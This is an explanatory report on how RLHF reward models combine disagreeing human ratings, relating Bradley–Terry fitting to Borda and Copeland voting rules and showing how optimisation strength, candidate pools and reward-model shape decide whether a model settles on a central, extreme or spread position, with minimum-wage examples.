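# How Aggregated Human Preference Ratings Shape the Positions AI Models Settle On

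## From human ratings to a trained model's position

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to each possible next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that a company has trained further, so that the continuation reads as a helpful answer. In much of this further training, people called raters read several answers to the same request and mark the better ones. The company then adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

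Raters mostly agree on many requests, but they disagree on how a model should answer "Should the country raise its minimum wage?" One rater wants a plain yes, another a plain no, and a third the arguments on each side. The company still ends up with one model, which will answer the question somehow. The model's position is the stance its answers express, even if that stance is to present several sides.

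### From text to comparisons

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of web pages, books and other text. If someone asks the model about the minimum wage right after this stage, it produces whatever tends to follow such a question in that text, which could be an op-ed, a forum argument or a list of further questions.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used an influential early version of the steps that follow to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts (the requests that users type), and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers, which produced the starting model. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and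 nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, each of them one rater's judgment that one answer is better than another.

Most of those answers came from the starting model. If that model never writes a flat "no" to the minimum-wage question, no rater can prefer one. The candidate pool is the set of answers that raters see, with the frequency of each, and it limits what a model can learn from ratings.

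### One score for everybody

The comparisons then train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(y) − r(y'))

Here y and y' are two answers to the same prompt, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater picks y over y'. Their scores are r(y) and r(y'), and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible.

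The formula has only one r, so it assumes that all raters share a single scale of quality and differ only by random noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer "yes, raise it" to "no, leave it", and the other 40 always prefer the reverse. The best-fitting scores put "yes" ahead by about 0.41. They would be the same if all 100 raters shared a weak preference for "yes" and each picked it six times in ten, so the scores can't show that the raters are split into two camps.

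With a third answer the trouble becomes visible. Let a both-sides answer be everyone's second choice. "Yes" now beats it 60–40, and it beats "no" 60–40. Scores that reproduce those two results predict that "yes" beats "no" by 69 to 31, when the true split is 60 to 40. No set of scores fits all three, so the fitting procedure has to compromise, and its way of compromising amounts to an aggregation rule: a procedure, stated or implicit, that turns many people's judgments into one ranking. (In the ideal case, Halpern and colleagues show, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to another drawn at random from the candidate pool.)

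### From scores to a policy

The last step changes the model itself. Researchers call the trained model a policy, meaning a set of probabilities over the possible answers to each prompt. Training rewards the policy for high-scoring answers and charges it for drifting away from the starting model. In the formulation that Halpern and colleagues use, the ideal end point gives each answer a probability proportional to

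π_start(y) × exp(β r(y))

where π_start(y) is the answer's probability under the starting model and β is the optimisation strength. A larger β means a harder push towards high scores. Take a starting model that says "yes" and "no" equally often, and the lead of 0.41 from above. With β at 1, the trained model says "yes" 60% of the time. With β at 10 it says "yes" 98% of the time, on the same ratings. A real training run need not reach this end point, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

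*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but uses the change in an answer's probability from the starting model as the answer's score.

The β in the original papers is the inverse of the β used here. Rafailov and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both use β for the strength of the penalty on drift, so their larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. The 0.02 in the InstructGPT paper corresponds to 50 in this report's convention.

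### Where a position can enter

Models are trained on large amounts of text before they are trained on human ratings, and that text is not politically balanced. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open model families and sorted the documents by political leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to about 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances in the models' answers (r = 0.88), and in most models the correlation was present before any preference training. However, eight issues is a small sample, and the correlation does not establish that the text caused the models' stances. The most lopsided datasets were smaller ones used later in training, the example answers and comparison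 data for the model OLMo 3, so the imbalance is not limited to web pages.

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers on rankings and on which passages were sensitive, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three quarters were under 35. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI collected only one rating for most comparisons, so for most pairs the data cannot show whether a second rater would have disagreed.

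Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list the contractors, the customers whose prompts made up much of the data, and themselves, since they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they warn that where raters disagree, the average rater's preference may be the wrong target. To check whether their result was peculiar to their own pool, they also asked a second group of contractors, who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. That is some evidence that the result holds for general helpfulness, but little evidence that it holds for questions like the minimum wage, because the second group came from the same vendors and only about 8% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated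 content.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that raters' social, cultural and political perspectives may carry over into the model, and that too uniform a group of raters fits it to a narrow set of expectations. This is plausible, but a slanted reward model does not by itself prove that the raters caused the slant. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, ran three openly available reward models on 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements matched by topic, such as the minimum wage. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, though right-leaning statements scored higher on taxation. The researchers then trained new reward models only on true and false factual statements, after removing the explicitly political content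 they found. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also leaned left. The researchers could not identify the cause, but the lean appeared without partisan raters. Since a reward model is built on a pre-trained language model, the pre-training text is an obvious possible cause.

Developer rules are the remaining influence on a model's position. These are the written principles, specifications or rater instructions in which a company says how its model should behave. The oldest way to apply them is through the raters. OpenAI told its contractors to reward "epistemic humility", and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged even on easy questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. The same instruction would lead raters to favour a both-sides answer on the minimum wage, whatever their own views.

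Developers can also apply rules without human raters. In Constitutional AI, as *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) summarises it, a developer writes explicit principles, a language model uses them to generate preference data, and those data train a model that scores answers. A newer method is the rubric, a list of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, scores one by one. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision in domains where no automatic check can determine whether an answer is right, and the minimum-wage question falls in such a domain.

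An experiment by Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, shows how directly a rubric can set a model's position. They turned the constitution that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and used 89 of them. Liberal argument and conservative argument were separate items, and the reward for an answer was a weighted sum of its item scores. They then raised the weight on conservative argument, lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount, and trained three open models on the answers that scored highest. All three moved towards conservative positions, even on topics absent from the training questions. Changing the two weights was enough to produce this shift, and no human compared any answers in the experiment. The size of the shift should be treated with some caution because another language model measured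 political lean.

### Who rates, how ratings are combined, how hard the model is optimised

People often confuse these three questions, usually by treating them all as a problem of biased raters. Suppose a released model answers the minimum-wage question with a firm yes every time. Perhaps nearly all its raters wanted that. Or perhaps only 60% did, and the developer kept only the majority label for each pair, discarding the other 40% of ratings. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments do this. Or the labels may have preserved the split, and a large β turned a small lead into near certainty. The model's answers look alike in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, a broader rater pool might help in the first case and do nothing in the last.

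The right way to combine ratings depends on their purpose, which companies seldom spell out. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, raters extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for, so disagreement is noise and a majority label is often enough. In the second, they provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. For a community's beliefs, Coyne prefers percentages to a majority label because the goal is to measure how opinion is split. In the third, raters have authority as a representative sample of the public entitled to help decide how the system behaves. Majority rule is then one natural starting point, but it needs a moral argument to support it. About 40 contractors screened for agreement with the researchers would not qualify as a representative sample, and their screening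 fits the first role much better.

The minimum-wage prompt involves more than one of these roles. Raters can be wrong about whether a given rise would reduce employment, which is a factual question, but whether higher pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others is a question of values. A rater who compares two whole answers gives a single verdict that combines both questions. Coyne recommends splitting the rating task into separate dimensions and treating each according to its role.

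### What "central" can mean

Whether ratings pull a model towards the centre depends on what "centre" means. Suppose five raters favour raising the hourly minimum wage by 0, 0, 1, 3 and 6 dollars. The mean is 2 dollars, which none of them chose, and the median is 1 dollar. The answer that the fewest raters object to could be different again, such as tying the wage to inflation, which might be nobody's favourite but tolerable to most.

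An answer that gives both sides contains no figure. It is central in that it doesn't choose a side, which some raters will like and others will find evasive. On a single left-to-right scale, it is also easy to confuse with an answer that says nothing of substance, because both fall near the middle. Gaebler and colleagues therefore scored liberal and conservative argument separately, to distinguish an answer that develops both positions from one that develops neither.

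A model that argues for the rise in half its replies and against it in the other half also averages out to the middle, although none of its replies is central in any of these senses. The stance score that Ceron and colleagues use, which runs from −1 to 1, is near zero for a model that agrees about as often as it disagrees.

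## Theory: which voting rule reward training applies when raters disagree

In the ideal case, a Bradley–Terry fit produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. An and Du (2026), in their review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that developers end up with this rule even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences.

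### The Borda theorem

Take one prompt. Let D(z) be the frequency of answer z in the candidate pool, and let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. In this notation, the Borda score of y is

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) P(y ≻ z)

If the draw happens to produce y itself, the comparison counts as a tie, worth half a win.

The theorem makes the idealising assumptions that there are enough ratings to determine every P(y ≻ z) exactly, and that the reward model can give each answer any score without changing the other scores. Under these assumptions, one answer has a higher fitted reward than another if and only if it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues prove this in three steps.

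The first step is to write down what training minimises. The best-fitting scores r are those with the smallest loss,

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))

which is large when the scores make the raters' actual choices look improbable. If the score of one answer y goes up slightly, the loss changes at the rate

D(y) × Σ_z D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

The square bracket holds the win rate that the formula predicts for y against z, minus the real one.

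At the best-fitting scores this rate must be zero for every answer, since otherwise a small change to some score would lower the loss further. Setting it to zero gives

Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda(y)

So the predictions for individual pairs can be wrong, but each answer's predicted average win rate over the pool equals its real one.

Replacing r(y) on the left-hand side with a variable t gives Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r(z)), which is the same function for every answer and always increases with t. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, which completes the proof.

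Sometimes no best-fitting scores exist. If every rater prefers one answer to all the others, raising that answer's score always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squared scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that when every pair counts equally, the penalty adds a term proportional to r(y) to the left-hand side of the identity. That term also rises with r(y), so the ranking is still the Borda ranking.

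Halpern and colleagues trace the identity in the second step to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did others later, always assuming that the data came from a single scale of quality. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues then applied the result to comparisons pooled from people with different preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also derives the Borda ranking from Bradley–Terry scores.

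### A case where the centre beats the majority's favourite

Suppose raters compare three answers to the minimum-wage question: a large rise (Left), a small rise (Centre) and no rise (Right). Fifty-five percent of the raters rank them Left, Centre, Right. The other 45% rank them Centre, Right, Left because they want a small rise but prefer no rise to a large one. Each pair of answers appears equally often.

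| Pair | Actual split | Split predicted by the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Left against Centre | 55–45 | 37–63 |
| Left against Right | 55–45 | 73–27 |
| Centre against Right | 100–0 | 82–18 |

Centre wins 45% of its comparisons with Left and all of its comparisons with Right, an average of 0.725. Left averages 0.55 and Right 0.225. If we fix Centre's reward at 0, the best-fitting rewards are about −0.53 for Left and −1.52 for Right. These rewards predict every split in the table incorrectly, and they predict that Centre beats Left when Left actually wins. But the predicted averages match the actual ones, as the theorem requires.

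Centre gets the highest reward even though a majority of raters prefers Left to Centre. A majority also prefers Left to Right, so Left is the Condorcet winner, the answer that beats each other answer in a one-to-one majority vote. Centre scores highest because every rater prefers it to Right, which is nobody's first choice. Without Right, Left would win 55–45.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the same structure. Three of five people rank blue first, then red, then green, and the other two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins 7 comparisons and blue 6, so the Borda count picks red. Without green, blue wins by three votes to two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a clear failure because they think a model should give the answer that most people prefer, and an option with no chance of winning shouldn't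 affect the outcome.

That is one standard among several. An argument for Centre is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 45% of raters rank Left last. People who think a model used by everybody should avoid answers that nearly half its users like least may be happy with the Borda result.

### Broad acceptability and the charge of blandness

The Borda count favours answers that most raters rank fairly high. An answer that many raters find acceptable wins whenever they compare it with something worse. A polarising answer wins nearly all its comparisons among its supporters but loses nearly all of them among its opponents, so it ends up somewhere in the middle of the ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to.

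Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this in a simulation. Each option was a number a between 0 and 1, and an option below 0.8 was worth a to everybody. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth either 2a or nothing, with equal probability, so their average value was still a. The fitted rewards followed the Borda score closely and departed from the average value. The definition of the Borda score gives an option with a = 0.9 a score of 0.5, the same as an option with a = 0.4, because people disagree about the first option's value.

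Halpern and colleagues report the usual criticism of the Borda count, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. A chatbot answer that lists considerations on the minimum wage without reaching a conclusion could therefore outrank a well-argued case for either side.

The Borda count does not always favour the middle. In the earlier example with 60 raters for "yes", 40 for "no" and a both-sides answer as everyone's second choice, the averages are 0.6 for "yes", 0.5 for both sides and 0.4 for "no". The majority's answer wins, and would still win however often raters saw each of the three answers. For a compromise to win, some raters must like it best. Suppose 55% of raters rank Left, Centre, Right, a second group ranks them in the reverse order, and a third group puts Centre first and divides evenly over second place. If all pairs are equally common,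 Centre overtakes Left only when the third group is larger than 20% of raters.

Whether Centre should win depends partly on how strongly people feel, which comparisons don't record. If the raters in the 55–45 electorate scored the answers from 0 to 10, the larger group might give Left 10, Centre 9 and Right 0, while the smaller group gave Centre 10, Right 9 and Left 0. Centre would then average 9.45 and Left 5.5. But the larger group could instead give Left 10, Centre 1 and Right 0, and the smaller group Centre 2, Right 1 and Left 0. Left would still average 5.5, but Centre would drop to 1.45. Both sets of scores produce the same comparisons, and so the same reward model.

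Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover even the order of the average scores from pooled comparisons of this kind, however many there are. Researchers would need richer data to do this. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons from each rater, recorded as coming from the same person, are enough to reconstruct the different types of rater if preferences have a fairly simple structure.

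A minority with a lot at stake can lose out as a result. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot for high school students, most of whom are well off. These students would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grants out. The majority saves a little time, but a poorer student could miss out on the aid they need to attend college.

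The same insensitivity also keeps a small group from gaining extra weight by holding extreme views. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda score is the average of its percentile in each rater's own ranking of the pool, so the most a rater can do against an answer is rank it last, however strongly they dislike it.

Raters can, however, gain influence by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. In the 55–45 electorate, supporters of Left could claim to prefer Right to Centre. If more than 35% of all raters did this, Centre's average would fall below 0.55 and Left would win. This would take considerable coordination and a fair idea of what other raters think, which seems unlikely among contractors paid by the task but more plausible if a company invited the public to vote on its model's answers.

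### Majority labels turn the rule into Copeland's

A developer who keeps only majority labels applies a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. Halpern and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels produces this ranking. In the Left, Centre, Right example, Left beats both Centre and Right, and Centre beats Right, so Left ranks first with two wins. This one data-cleaning step changes which position gets the highest reward, even though the raters and answers are the same as before.

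The labels also omit the size of each majority, so Centre's 100–0 win over Right counts the same as Left's 55–45 win over Centre.

Because the labels never conflict, the Bradley–Terry formula fits them better the further apart the scores are, so the gaps between scores grow without limit unless something stops them, such as a penalty on large scores or an early end to training. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared scores, added to a loss that counts each of the three pairs once, Left leads Centre by about 1.8. With a penalty ten times smaller, the lead is about 3.4. The gap therefore depends on a technical setting rather than on how divided the raters were, and a bigger gap makes later optimisation favour the higher-scoring position more strongly.

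Developers who collect only one rater's opinion on each pair, as OpenAI did for most of its InstructGPT comparisons, cannot take a majority vote. Over many similar comparisons, about 55% of the labels would favour Left over Centre, so the fit should stay closer to the Borda count.

### The candidate pool can change the winner

The Borda score of an answer depends on what raters compare it with. So far Left, Centre and Right have appeared equally often. Now let Right make up a share q of the pool. When the opponent is Left or Centre, Left's win rate is 5 percentage points higher than Centre's, if a comparison with an answer's own copy counts as a tie. When the opponent is Right, Left's win rate is 45 points lower. The difference between their Borda scores is therefore

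Borda(Left) − Borda(Centre) = 0.05(1 − q) − 0.45q = 0.05 − 0.5q

which is zero at q = 0.1. Left overtakes Centre once Right makes up less than 10% of the pool. This holds when Left and Centre appear equally often, and in fact it holds for any other division of the remaining share between them.

The starting model usually writes the answers that raters compare. If one in three of those answers opposes any rise, these raters produce a reward model that favours Centre, but if only one in twenty does, they produce one that favours Left. Under the Borda count, a starting model that seldom writes right-wing answers can therefore help a left-wing answer beat a moderate one, because the moderate answer has fewer easy comparisons to win.

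Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Language models often express one idea in many ways, so the pool may contain several versions of the same answer. For example, a pool might contain one text for each of Left, Centre and Right, all equally frequent. Adding eight paraphrases of Centre that raters consider just as good as the original reduces Right's share of the pool from a third to one eleventh, or about 9%. Left then replaces Centre in first place because the pool contains more copies of Centre.

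Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of an existing answer barely changes any answer's score. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit lacks this property and propose giving more weight to unusual answers. In their method, another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point in space, with similar texts close together. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the pool.

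Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with a unit square. Answers at three of its corners, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth answer is added at (0.9,1), close to the last corner, the answer at that corner drops to 0.025 and the new one gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only slightly more than the corner had alone, and the other two answers fall slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights, and the fitted rewards rank answers by their weighted average win rate. They prove that this version is robust to approximate clones, provided that raters feel much the same about answers that lie close together.

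Procaccia and colleagues also tried both methods on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". OpenAI's model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but art had the highest after the researchers added near-copies. With the weighted method, the averages for all three topics stayed roughly the same. The experiment shows that duplicates can change which answer a trained neural network favours, as well as in theory. It doesn't show how often this happens with human raters and ordinary data, as they acknowledge.

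The remedy has two further weaknesses on contested questions. First, an embedding may place "the minimum wage should rise" very close to "the minimum wage should not rise" because the sentences are almost identical, even though raters feel very differently about them. That would break the condition the proof relies on. Second, the result still depends on the choice of pool, because the weights replace the frequencies that the starting model produced with the proportions of the embedding space. In the Left, Centre, Right example, Right's weight would still decide the winner, and that weight would now depend on how much of the space lies nearest to Right. Halpern and colleagues make the related point that the method shifts the difficulty from finding duplicates to defining when two answers are close.

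### When a reward model contradicts all of its raters

The Borda count respects unanimity. If every rater prefers y to y', then anyone who prefers y' to some third answer also prefers y to it, so y has the higher Borda score. But the theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes scores from shared parameters, so a change that raises one answer's score changes others too.

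*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest model of this type, which describes each answer by a few numerical features and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Each rater's own ranking also comes from such a weighted sum. Ge and colleagues prove that, with the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of similar losses, the best-fitting reward can still put one answer above another when every rater prefers the reverse.

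An adapted version of their construction shows how it happens. Let the first feature be support for raising the minimum wage and the second be clarity of writing. Three answers have these values:

- A has support 2 and clarity 1.
- B has support 1 and clarity 1.
- C has support 0 and clarity 0.

Each answer also has a near-copy. The copies of A and B have 0.01 less support and the same clarity. The copy of C, called C*, has support of −0.01 and clarity of 0.02. Sixty percent of the raters value support and clarity equally. The other 40 percent dislike support and don't care about clarity.

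Every rater prefers C* to C. For the 60%, the gain in clarity outweighs the small loss of support, and for the 40%, less support is better. But most comparisons in the data are between A, B and C or their copies, and all of those split 60–40. The Bradley–Terry formula fits them best when the three answers are equally spaced in reward. Their support values of 2, 1 and 0 are already evenly spaced, so a weight of about 0.27 on support produces that spacing, and clarity gets a weight close to zero. C* therefore gets a lower reward than C because it has slightly less support, even though every rater prefers it. The unanimous comparison hardly affects the weights because the features of C* and C differ so little.

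Majority labels solve only part of the problem. Ge and colleagues show that training a linear reward on them restores one desirable property. If the majority verdicts form a consistent ranking that a linear reward can express, training finds it. But they also prove that every linear method that uses only the direction of each majority must sometimes violate unanimity by ranking an answer above one that every rater prefers to it. Their alternative never violates unanimity. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the answer with the most majority wins that a linear reward can place there. They present this method as a theoretical benchmark and don't claim that it outperforms existing RLHF.

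This may not fully apply to the large reward models that companies use. The linear case corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a final layer on top of it, but companies often train the whole network, which can change the features as well as the weights. Halpern and colleagues treat the linear model as a convenient special case.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that the problem can still occur with a more flexible reward. It can occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. Two features and three raters are enough to cause it in both cases. However, their counterexamples need more answers as the reward becomes more flexible, from 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10.

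These existence proofs show that a reward model of any given size will fail on some set of answers, but a company's data may look nothing like that set. A network flexible enough to fit every comparison in its data comes close to the independent scores of the Borda theorem, where unanimity holds. That gives some reassurance about answers in the training data but much less about new answers, which reward models are mainly used to score.

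Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is also rare in a large and varied rater pool. They think the result matters more when the "voters" are a handful of principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which produces its own comparisons. A reward model could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than the alternative. If they are right, developers who replace raters with written principles still face the problem.

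The most practical suggestion from this work is to choose carefully which answers raters compare. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that comparisons of a common kind, or between answers with very different features, use up most of a reward model's limited capacity. For linear rewards, they show that unanimity holds again in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the two answers in each pair are always equally far apart. Even then, the reward model can contradict a consistent set of majority verdicts. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the fitting procedure. Its algorithm reduces both kinds of violation, but it too is limited to linear rewards, and the paper leaves the extension to non-linear ones open.

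## Theory: when training ends at a central position, an extreme one or a spread

A fitted reward model ranks answers, but the developer still has to turn that ranking into a policy. The same rewards can produce a model that gives several answers, each about as often as raters favoured it, or one that gives the top answer nearly every time.

### How a small majority becomes a near-certainty

For a single prompt, training looks for the policy π that maximises

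Σ_y π(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_start)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_start(y)), which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_start(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Log Z is the same for every π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy. Comparing two answers removes Z:

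π*(y) / π*(y') = [π_start(y) / π_start(y')] × exp(β (r(y) − r(y')))

Training therefore multiplies the starting odds by a factor that grows exponentially with β. Many papers define β as the inverse of the β used here.

Suppose 55% of raters prefer "yes, raise the minimum wage" to "no". The fitted reward gap is log(55/45), or about 0.20. The table shows how often the model outputs "yes" after training if it did so 50% or 10% of the time before.

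| β | Even start | Start at 10% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 23% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% |

With an even start and β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With β at 20, it almost always sides with the majority, although the raters and the reward model are the same. OpenAI's setting for InstructGPT corresponds to a β of 50. A model trained to the ideal end point at that value would give the minority's answer about once in 23,000 replies, though real training runs usually stop well short of that point. But when β is small, as the right-hand column shows, the model mostly keeps the position it had before it was trained on the ratings.

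Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse, a term from Xiao and colleagues (2024). Optimisation concentrates on a few favoured answers even when the reward supports a wider range. In the example, the reward model accurately records the 55–45 split as a gap of 0.20, and the minority's answer disappears because of how training uses that gap.

The formula assumes that training always measures drift from the same starting model. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, studies what happens when this reference point moves. Agents in a network, each with its own preference data, update their policies in rounds while observing one another. If each agent stays tied to its own original policy, the agents keep distinct policies that give every answer some probability. If each round's reference point is instead an average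 of the agents' current policies, and the rewards for answers are fixed, all the agents normally end up with the same single answer, because the odds in its favour keep growing by a constant factor every round.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer trains one model repeatedly, each time penalizing only drift from the latest version. After t rounds the exponent is tβr(y), so twenty rounds at β = 1 turn the 55–45 split into 98–2, just as one round at β = 20 does. The result assumes that every update reaches its exact optimum, which doesn't happen in real training. Vojnović tested one case outside that assumption, using three language models and three attributes from a human-rated dataset, and the models reached the answer that the theory predicts.

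### Peaked and linear rewards

Strong optimisation leads to the answer with the highest reward, so training ends at a moderate position only if a moderate answer has the highest reward. For example, answers could lie on a scale x from −1 (firmly against a rise) to 1 (firmly in favour), with the starting model's answers spread evenly across it.

If the reward is r(x) = −0.1(x − 0.2)², it peaks at a stance of 0.2. The trained policy is a bell curve centered on that stance. Raising β narrows the curve without moving its center, so the model becomes more consistent but stays just as moderate. At β = 100, about two thirds of the answers lie within 0.22 of the peak.

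If the reward is r(x) = 0.1x, the two ends of the scale differ by 0.2, which means raters prefer a firm yes to a firm no by only 55 to 45. The average stance is 0.03 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 20 and 0.90 at β = 100, and it approaches 1 as β increases further. If the raters' preference were ten times weaker, a β ten times larger would produce the same average stance. With a linear reward, even a slight preference therefore moves the model to the end of the scale if β is large enough.

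Both shapes can arise in practice. We would expect a peak if each rater has a favourite level and likes an answer less the further it is from that level. A linear reward can arise because the reward model is too simple. If support for a rise is represented by a single feature with a single weight, as in the linear models that Ge and colleagues analysed, more support always increases the reward or always decreases it, even if every rater wants something moderate.

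A flexible reward model can have a similar problem when most candidate answers fall on one side of the position raters like best. Suppose raters like a rise of 3 dollars best, but the starting model rarely proposes more than 3. Raters then prefer the larger rise in nearly every comparison, and the data contain little evidence that the reward should fall above 3 dollars. Whether training overshoots depends on how the network extrapolates and on whether the penalty for drift keeps the policy close to the answers raters saw.

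A policy can end up at the extremes even when the ranking favours the middle. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of user who want summaries of different lengths. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse values. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The average values are 1.33 for short and long summaries and 1 for medium ones. As β grows, a policy trained on these averages splits evenly between short and long summaries and produces almost no medium ones, even though its average length is moderate.

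Pooled comparisons produce a different ranking. Shirali and colleagues show that the medium summary has the highest Borda score, which they call "mediocrity promotion". The effect is very small in their example. A medium summary beats a short one in 50.3% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.013. If the policy initially produces the three lengths equally often, β = 1 leaves each at about a third, and even β = 50 raises the medium summary only to 49%. The Borda theorem describes the order of the rewards, but a model's position also depends on the gaps between them.

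A similar disagreement appears in data from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated a reward for each answer in three political groups. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third preference. The average reward favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each option appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. The estimates depend on an assumed model of how people choose, so the example mainly shows that the two standards can disagree on realistic data.

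### Mean or median

Suppose five raters want to raise the hourly minimum wage by 0, 0, 1, 5 and 9 dollars. If each rater's loss is the squared distance between an answer and their own figure, the average loss for an answer x is

(x − 3)² + 12.4

which is lowest at 3, the mean. A developer who asks raters for numbers and fits a model to them by least squares gets this result.

Majority votes lead to the median instead, if each rater prefers the answer closer to their own figure. One dollar beats 3 dollars because the raters at 0, 0 and 1 prefer it, and it beats 0 because the raters at 1, 5 and 9 do. The median beats every other figure on a single scale in the same way, so it is the Condorcet winner and receives the highest reward under majority labels.

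The mean and median can be far apart when opinion is lopsided. If the rater at 9 dollars wanted 90, the mean would jump to 19.2 and the median would still be 1. People who want the strength of a demand to count may see that as a weakness of the median, because the two raters who want large rises can't increase it by asking for more.

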